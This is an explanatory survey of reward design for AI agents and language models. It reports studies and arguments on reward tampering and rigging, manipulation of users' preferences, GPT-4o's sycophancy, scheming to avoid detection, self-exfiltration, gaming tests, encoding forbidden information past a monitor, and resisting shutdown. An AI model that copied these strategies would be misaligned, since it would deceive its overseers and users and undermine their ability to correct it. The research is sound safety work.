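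Rewarding confidence has a similar weakness. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 0.97 bits. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.08 bits, regardless of which answer is right. As with the blank wall, the model can get the reward by making its own output predictable, for example by repeating one phrase. How far a real model does this depends on how long training lasts and how strongly engineers penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour.

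### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that stay

For alignment, it matters whether an exploration bonus disappears once the agent has explored its environment. A visit-count bonus fades in a small environment, and the task reward then determines which policy is best. But the bonus may never fade for an agent that browses the internet, where nearly every page is new.

The recency bonus in the worm experiment is permanent even in a grid of nine cells, because any move becomes rewarding again once the agent has gone long enough without making it. If the agent repeats each move about every 20 steps, it receives roughly 9,400 in reward from the bonus over its life and about 60 from its 409 worms. If worms stopped appearing, the agent would lose less than 1% of its reward and would have little reason to stop going around the corridors. It does what the designer wants only because going around the corridors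 happens to be a good way to find worms.

If engineers gave the agent a memory of the corridors it had checked but kept the old reward, it would still earn more from patrolling than from going where the worm was likely to be. Engineers therefore need to review a reward that makes up for an agent's weakness whenever that weakness goes away.

Drives like hunger are designed to be permanent. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that such drives could let robots learn to meet several needs without a reward from outside the body. If a robot's entire reward came from its own charge and temperature, its task would be to keep itself running, and anything useful it did for people would be a means to that.

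A reward signal that fades can also be harmful. Under group scoring, a language model learns nothing more from a question once all its attempts give the same answer, so a unanimous wrong answer remains. An agent whose novelty bonus fades still has a task reward that can correct its mistakes, but a model trained only on agreement does not.

Sorg's separation of the two roles lets designers check an agent by measuring it with the designer's reward alone. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in a grid where the agent had to open boxes to get food. The best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes, among other things. With some others, the agent kept both boxes open even more often, but it spent so much time opening them that it ate less.

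## What happens when the reward is revised while the agent learns?

Engineers often change a reward during training, and the effect depends on what determines when and how it changes. Some changes follow a schedule that the engineers set in advance and the agent can't affect. The corridor's reward is fixed, but engineers could instead start with a bonus of 0.5 for entering cell 2 and lower it by 0.1 every 1,000 episodes. Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 would be optimal until the bonus fell to 0.2, when walking to the goal would become better.

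When engineers refit a reward model to fresh feedback, the agent's behavior affects the revised reward, because people judge what the agent currently produces. The reward may instead be fixed but unknown to the agent, which has to infer it from what people say and do, so only the agent's estimate changes. Refitting and inferring can look the same from outside, since a person's answer redirects the agent in both, but they can give the agent very different incentives.

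### Fresh labels for new behaviour

Refitting the reward model on new labels can correct errors left from the first round. In the earlier example, one mistaken comparison led a reward model to score reply C above the better reply A. Suppose the policy now produces C half the time and A the other half. About half of all new pairs then compare the two, and annotators prefer A in about 88% of them, so a few hundred new labels are enough to correct the score. But if the policy already produces only C, every new pair compares C with C, and the labels contain no information about A. Engineers therefore have to refit while the policy still produces varied replies, or include older replies in the comparisons.

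Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice. A large "gold" reward model, standing in for human annotators, chose the better answer to each, and a new, smaller reward model learned from those choices. The policy then trained on the new reward model. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold one. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every design.

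Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, but fitting the reward model then takes more computation every round. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so correcting a reward doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from the old one.

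The gold model's judgments don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, as a person's can, so the method may look better in this experiment than it would with human raters. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether human-feedback training would reach a good reward if it ran forever.

Frequent updates can also damage the reward model. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model that scored partial solutions to mathematics problems learned continuously alongside the policy. With naive updates, its accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates prevented the collapse. In a separate test with another small language model, balancing raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4 to 16.7.

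A reward model can also lose what it learned earlier. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a student language model whose reward comes from a second model, which is trained to distinguish the student's replies from a teacher's. If the second model trains only on the student's latest replies, it can stop detecting faults that the student no longer shows but could show again. The proposed remedy is to train the second model on a mix of student replies, with a fraction ρ drawn from a pool of earlier ones and the rest from the current policy. Pooling comparisons across rounds relies on the same idea.

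Updating the reward as labels arrive may greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels collected during training to match the performance of training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Their method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and chooses informative comparisons, so updating alone may not explain the tenfold reduction. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

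Some methods update the reward model without new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's own outputs to improve the reward model. This can adapt the reward model to new kinds of replies, but it's less clear how it would correct a high score that the reward model already gives to a bad reply.

### Choosing which reward to learn

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the reward stays fixed within each round, and the policy is not rewarded for how its replies affect the next reward model. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) considered an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it, in one continuous run. Such an agent can gain by influencing which reward function it learns.

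Suppose an office robot learns its task by asking one person whether to tidy the kitchen or sort the archive, and it adopts whichever task that person names. Tidying the kitchen is easy and earns a reward of 10 if that is its task. Sorting the archive is hard and earns 2 if that is its task. If the robot asks the manager a neutral question, the two answers are equally likely, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it asks a clerk who is certain to say "the kitchen", its expected reward is 10, so it asks the clerk.

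The robot learns nothing from the clerk, because it knew the answer beforehand. If only the manager's view counts, and a tidy kitchen is worth nothing when she wants the archive sorted, the robot's true expected reward is 5. The robot would even accept a penalty of 3 for asking the clerk, since 7 is still more than 6. Tidying the kitchen without asking would then earn 3 more under either reward, but without an answer the robot would give each task a probability of one half and expect only 5.

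Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, the average of the possible rewards weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. The robot's process is riggable because asking the manager gives an even mixture of the two tasks, while asking the clerk gives the kitchen alone. They prove that the rewards in any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent accepts a guaranteed loss under all of them, as the robot does when it gives up reward to get the clerk's answer.

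A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward and the agent merely discovers those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about μ, but not which reward goes with which μ. Any other process is influenceable.

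A process can be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, white and black are each 50% likely to be the rewarded side, so the average reward function is the same and the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing.

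Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent can ask its parents which career to follow. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it doesn't ask, it treats both careers as equally likely. The experimenters take the mother's answer as correct. The last column shows a "counterfactual" agent, which always aims for the career the mother would name.

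| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | True return | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would lower its expected return.

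A general remedy is to base the reward on something the agent can't affect, as the counterfactual agent does. An agent told to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can rig the outcome by writing the reward itself. It can't affect the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid rigging, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent, and this conflicts with the main reason for collecting fresh feedback.

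### Agents that could alter their reward

An agent might also bypass the learning process and change the reward directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with its inputs. A self-driving car tampers with an input if it exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

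Their main example is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly starts with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Passing the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also walk around the user or step on tiles that switch the signs. With two rocks and one diamond, it could set both rewards to +1 and earn up to 3 per step, compared with 1 for pushing only the diamond into the goal area. An ordinary agent that maximises its observed reward switches the signs.

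Everitt and colleagues examine four ways to remove this incentive.

| Remedy | How the agent judges a plan | Behaviour in the grid | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward, expecting changes | By its present reward, knowing that its later actions will follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, gives no information about the world, and scores only states of the world |
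| Current reward, ignoring changes | By its present reward, as if that reward would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world |
| Direct learning | By the reward the user has in mind, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | The designer has correctly modelled how corrections relate to the intended reward |
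| Counterfactual reward | By the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | The agent can work out what would have happened under that policy |

An agent that expects its reward to change has a reason to protect the current one, so it resists good corrections as well as accidental changes. If the agent ignores possible changes, it has no reason to resist them, but it also can't prepare for a correction. Direct learning and the counterfactual reward let an agent plan for several possible rewards, which might make it more careful about side effects. These agents may still seek information in undesirable ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

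The assumptions can fail in realistic settings. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function then affects the world independently of the agent's actions, so the argument against tampering no longer holds.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the full history or on the agent's beliefs. A history-based reward could penalise the step that corrupted a sensor, but it requires some fixed course of action that reliably does the task. A belief-based reward uses the agent's own estimate of the situation, so fooling a camera doesn't help the agent if it knows the camera has been fooled. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

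### When the agent changes people's preferences

Everitt and colleagues assume that the user has one fixed task in mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person's preferences as something that can change over time, including as a result of the system's actions.

In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. By his current standards, the first showing is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the theories is worth a total of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made by his standards at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

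Using Bob's initial preferences throughout gives a better result if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when engineers fit the reward model, the best policy keeps him believing them and draws him back if he later changes his mind. Periodic retraining may not help, because if the system has preserved Bob's preferences, he will express the same ones again.

Optimising a person's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimises his original preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then loses 10 units of reward per step by his new standards.

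Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably make it safer. A one-step planner has no reason to spend time converting Bob, but it will choose clickbait that gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon lets the planner take that loss into account, but also makes slower forms of influence possible and worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. But some influence is desirable, such as a good teacher's effect on what a student values. Carroll and colleagues argue that the formal structure alone may not show which preferences should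 count, since a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, whose training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

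Most offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. It began a full rollback on 28 April. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward, so it was a poor way to detect a fault in that reward.

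OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it gives no evidence that the model set out to alter anyone's preferences. A reply can raise the score just by pleasing the user immediately. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting could discourage flattery that users later regret, but by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, it could also reward a system for making users easier to satisfy.

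### Agents that don't know their reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The function is fixed, and the robot updates its beliefs about it as the human acts. Everitt and colleagues classify this as direct learning. Asking a clerk whose answer it already knows would be useless to such a robot, because that answer isn't evidence about the reward.

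The human also gains by teaching. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with every possible preference equally likely and took this choice at face value would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each. The robot's items are then worth 50, a gain of 4.1, while the human's own items are worth only 0.02 less.

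The robot's uncertainty can also give it a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces the plan and the human switches it off exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks.

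Critics object that the robot loses this reason to defer as it learns, a problem they call fully updated deference. Once the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8, and deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 9.9. If the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is worth only about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. The robot may always have some uncertainty, but it has no reason to defer if it can learn nothing more about the reward from the human's order.

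Everitt and colleagues give the main part of a reply to this objection when they discuss direct learning. An agent that ignores a correction because it really is wrong does no harm by the user's own standards. The objection then applies only when the agent is wrongly confident, for instance because its designers misjudged how people's orders relate to what they want. But that is also when people most need the off switch to work. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that any model of how behaviour reflects preferences will be partly wrong, so it is important to know how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward.

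Designers can at least make the robot's model of people more realistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game that also doesn't require the human to be rational. A robot that expects people to make mistakes is less likely to conclude too much from one action, but its model of those mistakes can also be wrong.

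Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with an agent that plans as if its method of learning would never change. The agent would still learn from people, but it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing that method. If its inferences started to go wrong, the user could freeze the reward or substitute another. This safeguard doesn't require the agent to stay uncertain, but training must produce an agent that really plans this way.

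## Does it matter what the reward is able to see?

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, and it moves some of the money to its own account. A reward based on the company's annual profit depends only on outcomes, and the theft would lower it slightly. A reward based on the payment log depends on the agent's steps, and the theft would lower it a lot if whoever checks the log recognised the theft. A reward could also depend on the agent's internal states, such as its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an output. The plan to steal might then lower the reward even if the payment looked ordinary.

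None of the six usual contrasts captures this difference. A reward based on the payment log can be sparse or dense, hand-coded or learned, fixed or updated. Byrnes's term "behaviourist" covers rewards based on outcomes and those based on visible steps, which make up nearly all rewards in use. Curiosity is one of the few exceptions.

### Not stealing and not getting caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He calls this scheming even if the system never finds such a chance, so his claim is about the system's motives.

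A designer who wants an agent not to steal gives it a negative reward for stealing, but the agent receives that reward only when someone or something detects the theft. A penalty for stealing therefore produces exactly the same rewards in training as a penalty for getting caught. The agent has to break rules occasionally to learn what they are, and no checker catches every violation, especially borderline ones. Because some violations go unpunished, the agent's rewards fit "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" better than "follow the rules". Byrnes expects training to strengthen whichever motive fits better.

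If a theft adds 10 to the reward and detection subtracts 50, a theft with detection probability p has an expected reward of 10 − 50p. A clumsy theft that the checker detects 90% of the time loses 35 on average, while a careful one that it detects 2% of the time gains 9. An honest agent gets 0, so the policy with the highest expected reward is to steal carefully. Raising the penalty to 1,000 turns the careful theft into an average loss of 10, but any theft with less than a 1% chance of detection still has a positive expected reward.

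In the last step of the argument, Byrnes expects an agent that has learned to like small undetected violations to generalise to liking large ones. His main example is an AI in a laboratory that would, if it could do so secretly, copy itself onto the internet and have the copy gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal. For example, it could buy computing power for an AI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes acknowledges that this shows only that the plan would raise the reward, and that training often fails to find the best available strategy.

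He also assumes that the AI's competence comes mainly from reinforcement learning. He mostly has in mind a future system that learns and plans the way he thinks the brain does. He extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning replaces pretraining (learning to predict text) as the overwhelming source of their abilities, which he doesn't think is true of current models. He thinks training from human feedback mostly makes an already capable model more polite and relevant. He is more worried about verifiable rewards, because models trained on them have often lied and cheated, and more such training could weaken the good behaviour that comes from pretraining.

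### Objections to the argument

One of the eight objections Byrnes answers is that developers could set traps, known as honeypots, in which the agent thinks it can break a rule unobserved, and punish it when it does. He gives the example of a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner will still get on it, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want to stay. But the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him, so Byrnes also has to show that an AI would have a comparable desire early in training.

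Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, so training should favour it. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms handle exceptions easily. For example, an agent playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. Simplicity could decide between two motives that fit the rewards equally well, but each undetected violation is evidence for the exception.

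Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested using a reward that becomes smarter along with the agent, which Byrnes takes to mean that AI assistants would help to catch violations. Byrnes grants that the assistants might keep a comparably capable agent from getting very far from small deceptions to large ones, but he argues that they would still miss some violations and the agent would still learn to want to avoid detection. A critic in the comments, whom the post's changelog calls Rohin, replies that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The theft example supports this. With a penalty of 50, if every theft open to the agent has at least a 30% chance of detection, the agent gets the most reward by being honest, even though the checker misses many thefts.

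The same critic points out that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it reinforces power-seeking only if the power leads to reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answers that people plan far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The critic thinks Byrnes's argument supports "this might happen" more than "this is doomed", which seems right. The incentive to avoid detection follows from how the reward works, but Byrnes supports the leap to much larger ambitions with analogies, not experiments. Other motives could also fit the same rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking.

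Behavioural tests can't easily show whether a model is honest, because a model that avoids detection also looks honest. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law but hides it so well that he appears both law-abiding and unusually successful. With the evaluation company Apollo Research, OpenAI measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that models may also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the drop could come from models behaving well because they knew they were being tested.

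Evidence about what training rewarded might be more informative. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI and assess, among other things, the claim that training did not incentivise subversion.

### Rewards triggered by a thought

Byrnes bases his alternative on people, who sometimes follow rules even when nobody is watching. He suggests that part of the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking. One such reward, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering, even if she is far away. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant to impress people one admires and, less strongly, to imagine impressing them. He identifies this weaker reward with pride and guesses that some people seek it thousands of times a day.

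With a reward like this, "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing" no longer earn the same reward. Someone who is about to steal and imagines what their friends would think gets a negative reward at that moment, even if no one finds out.

The brain would need some way to recognise such thoughts, and Byrnes uses spiders to explain how it could. Evolution could build in a detector for a large spider in view, but probably not one for the belief that a spider is hiding nearby. If only a visible spider triggered the negative reward, a person would soon learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. A detector that learns from moments when a spider is in view avoids this problem. Thinking about a hidden spider involves many of the same concepts, so the detector responds to the thought as well, and the thought then triggers a real negative reward.

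A detector for people could work in the same way. When a friend is in the room, the senses confirm it, and the detector can learn from the match. But if the detector also learned when someone was only thinking about the friend, it would learn to stop responding to the thought, because the senses would not confirm that the friend was there. In Byrnes's account, it therefore stops updating when no person is present.

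This is all a hypothesis about the brain. People clearly feel compassion and pride, but it is much less clear that these feelings come from a built-in reward function, that learned detectors feed into it, or that the detectors stop updating when nobody is there. Byrnes says his account needs much more experimental evidence, including data on how the brain is wired. He also doesn't have a finished reward function that an engineer could use.

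Copying these drives wouldn't guarantee good behaviour either. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person feels proud of mocking a stranger's jeans because their friends would approve. A commenter on his scheming post asks whether an imperfect reward based on thoughts has the same flaw as a behaviourist one, since an agent could learn to get around the detector. Byrnes partly agrees, and he thinks curiosity, which isn't behaviourist, makes alignment harder.

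### Rewards from activations

AI developers can record their models' activations directly, so a reward based on internal states is easier to build for a model than to find in a brain. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations recorded while the model behaves in known ways, such as answering honestly and dishonestly. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability.

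Suppose the reward for the bill-paying agent subtracts 20 times a probe's estimate of the probability of deception. If the estimate is 0.8, a theft that earns 10 would get 10 − 20 × 0.8 = −6, even if nobody noticed it. An honest payment that the probe mistakenly scored at 0.8 would also lose 16 points. One comment on Byrnes's post proposes studying penalties of this kind in small artificial environments to learn when agents still learn to misbehave. The general risk is that basing rewards on a detector's readings can teach a model to change those readings.

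Developers also use activations for monitoring, which doesn't require including the results in the reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI runs activation classifiers alongside automated investigators to look for safety violations. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI stops the process that caused it. Zvi reports that researchers from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse model internals at OpenAI to monitor training runs. Neither account describes the results as part of a reward.

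OpenAI also has a stated policy to avoid grading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The company has disclosed that automated graders nevertheless had access to this text in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

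### Approval in place of later results

Byrnes wants the reward to depend on more than visible behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the later results of each action from the reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

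If an agent covers a camera now and collects extra points ten steps later, ordinary reinforcement learning makes covering the camera more likely. Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Step rewards usually serve as denser feedback and still count toward a total over the whole run, but under MONA the agent maximises each step's reward separately.

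In the corridor, suppose the approval for a move is the discounted value of the cell it leads to under "always go right". Together with the immediate reward, this gives exactly the Q-function rewards that made an agent pace between cells 1 and 2 forever. A MONA agent walks straight to the goal because it compares only the rewards for its current move, instead of adding up rewards over time. In cell 1, it compares 0.9 for going right with 0.73 for going left, and in cell 2 it compares 1 with 0.81.

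Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval is perfect in this sense. If the approval instead reflects the value of following some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They also use a causal diagram to show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by misleading the overseer about that action.

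### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct but was not told to check how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

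In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably also gave thorough tests slightly higher ratings, as a human overseer might. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can work when the overseer rates the first step of a hack slightly below honest work, but it doesn't show what happens when the overseer rates them equally. MONA also doesn't stop a model from hard-coding the expected answers when it writes the program, because that takes only one step. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code.

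The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

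The model with ordinary training scored above this limit. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. The difference between the two models therefore seems to come from how training assigned credit, not from the monitor.

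The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when a camera records a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box for another point. Each step reduces the reward by only 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra point always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps. Using the released training data, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none, while the MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When an agent began by always blocking the camera, training it with MONA made it stop.

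### Where the approval comes from

These results depend on approval that doesn't use the actual outcome. In a variation of the loan experiment, more information about results made the reward less safe. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy's loan decision earned a reward. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, so the hack returned.

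Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can mislead the overseer about one action |
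| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | The predictors may expect a hack to succeed without telling the overseer |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | The same incentives as ordinary training |

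An overseer who rewards actions based on their predicted outcomes can still reward a bad long-term plan if the predictions are wrong. Filan raises an objection by Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book. The overseer might approve of the first paragraph because they expect the book to succeed, without realising that it will be propaganda. They would then be rewarding the AI for starting a long deceptive plan, even though the AI never learns from the book's actual success.

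Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera experiment with learned approval, calculated from two classifiers that predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack the reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

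### The cost in performance

MONA agents can't learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see its value beforehand. For example, Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Missing such moves would have no benefit in Go, where the reward for winning is exactly right. In the loan experiment, however, the reward that MONA gave up came from the discrimination the designers wanted to prevent.

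Developers can let the agent consider a few later steps, but this also makes longer hacks possible. In the camera grid, a longer horizon helped agents trained with poor approval complete the task, but beyond some point they began to block the camera. MONA also offers little protection if a single step is long enough to do serious damage or too long for the overseer to judge. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of that time, whose mistakes they considered detectable and limited in harm.

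Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make an AI much less capable. One commenter on his post adds that many valuable tasks may take a year or more and be hard to divide into parts that an overseer can judge separately. Yet Byrnes thinks that current language-model training resembles MONA in some ways, and that this limits the harm from behaviourist rewards. He warns that developers may abandon these MONA-like features as they trade safety for capability.

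## Do reward properties matter through the optimal policy or through the learning trajectory?

A bill-paying agent receives the reward for careful theft only if it tries one. The argument that it will learn careful theft is based on the best policy under its reward. A theft with a 2% chance of detection earns more on average than honesty, the argument goes, so training should favour it. But an agent that has paid ten thousand bills honestly may be far from the policy with the highest return, with nothing in its experience to push it closer.

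One view is that a designer should judge a reward by its optimal policy, because training is a search for high return and better training gets closer to the optimum. The other is that a reward affects an agent only through the updates it causes, which depend on what the agent happened to do in training, so the optimal policy can be irrelevant. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, has made influential arguments for both views.

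### Why most optimal policies avoid shutdown

If reward properties matter through the optimal policy, we can learn about future agents by working out what optimal policies have in common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this without choosing a particular reward.

Suppose an agent ends up either switched off, running in room A or running in room B, and stays that way forever. The rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders give the 10 to being switched off. In the other four, the optimal policy keeps the agent running. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, being switched off is best in only a tenth of the orders.

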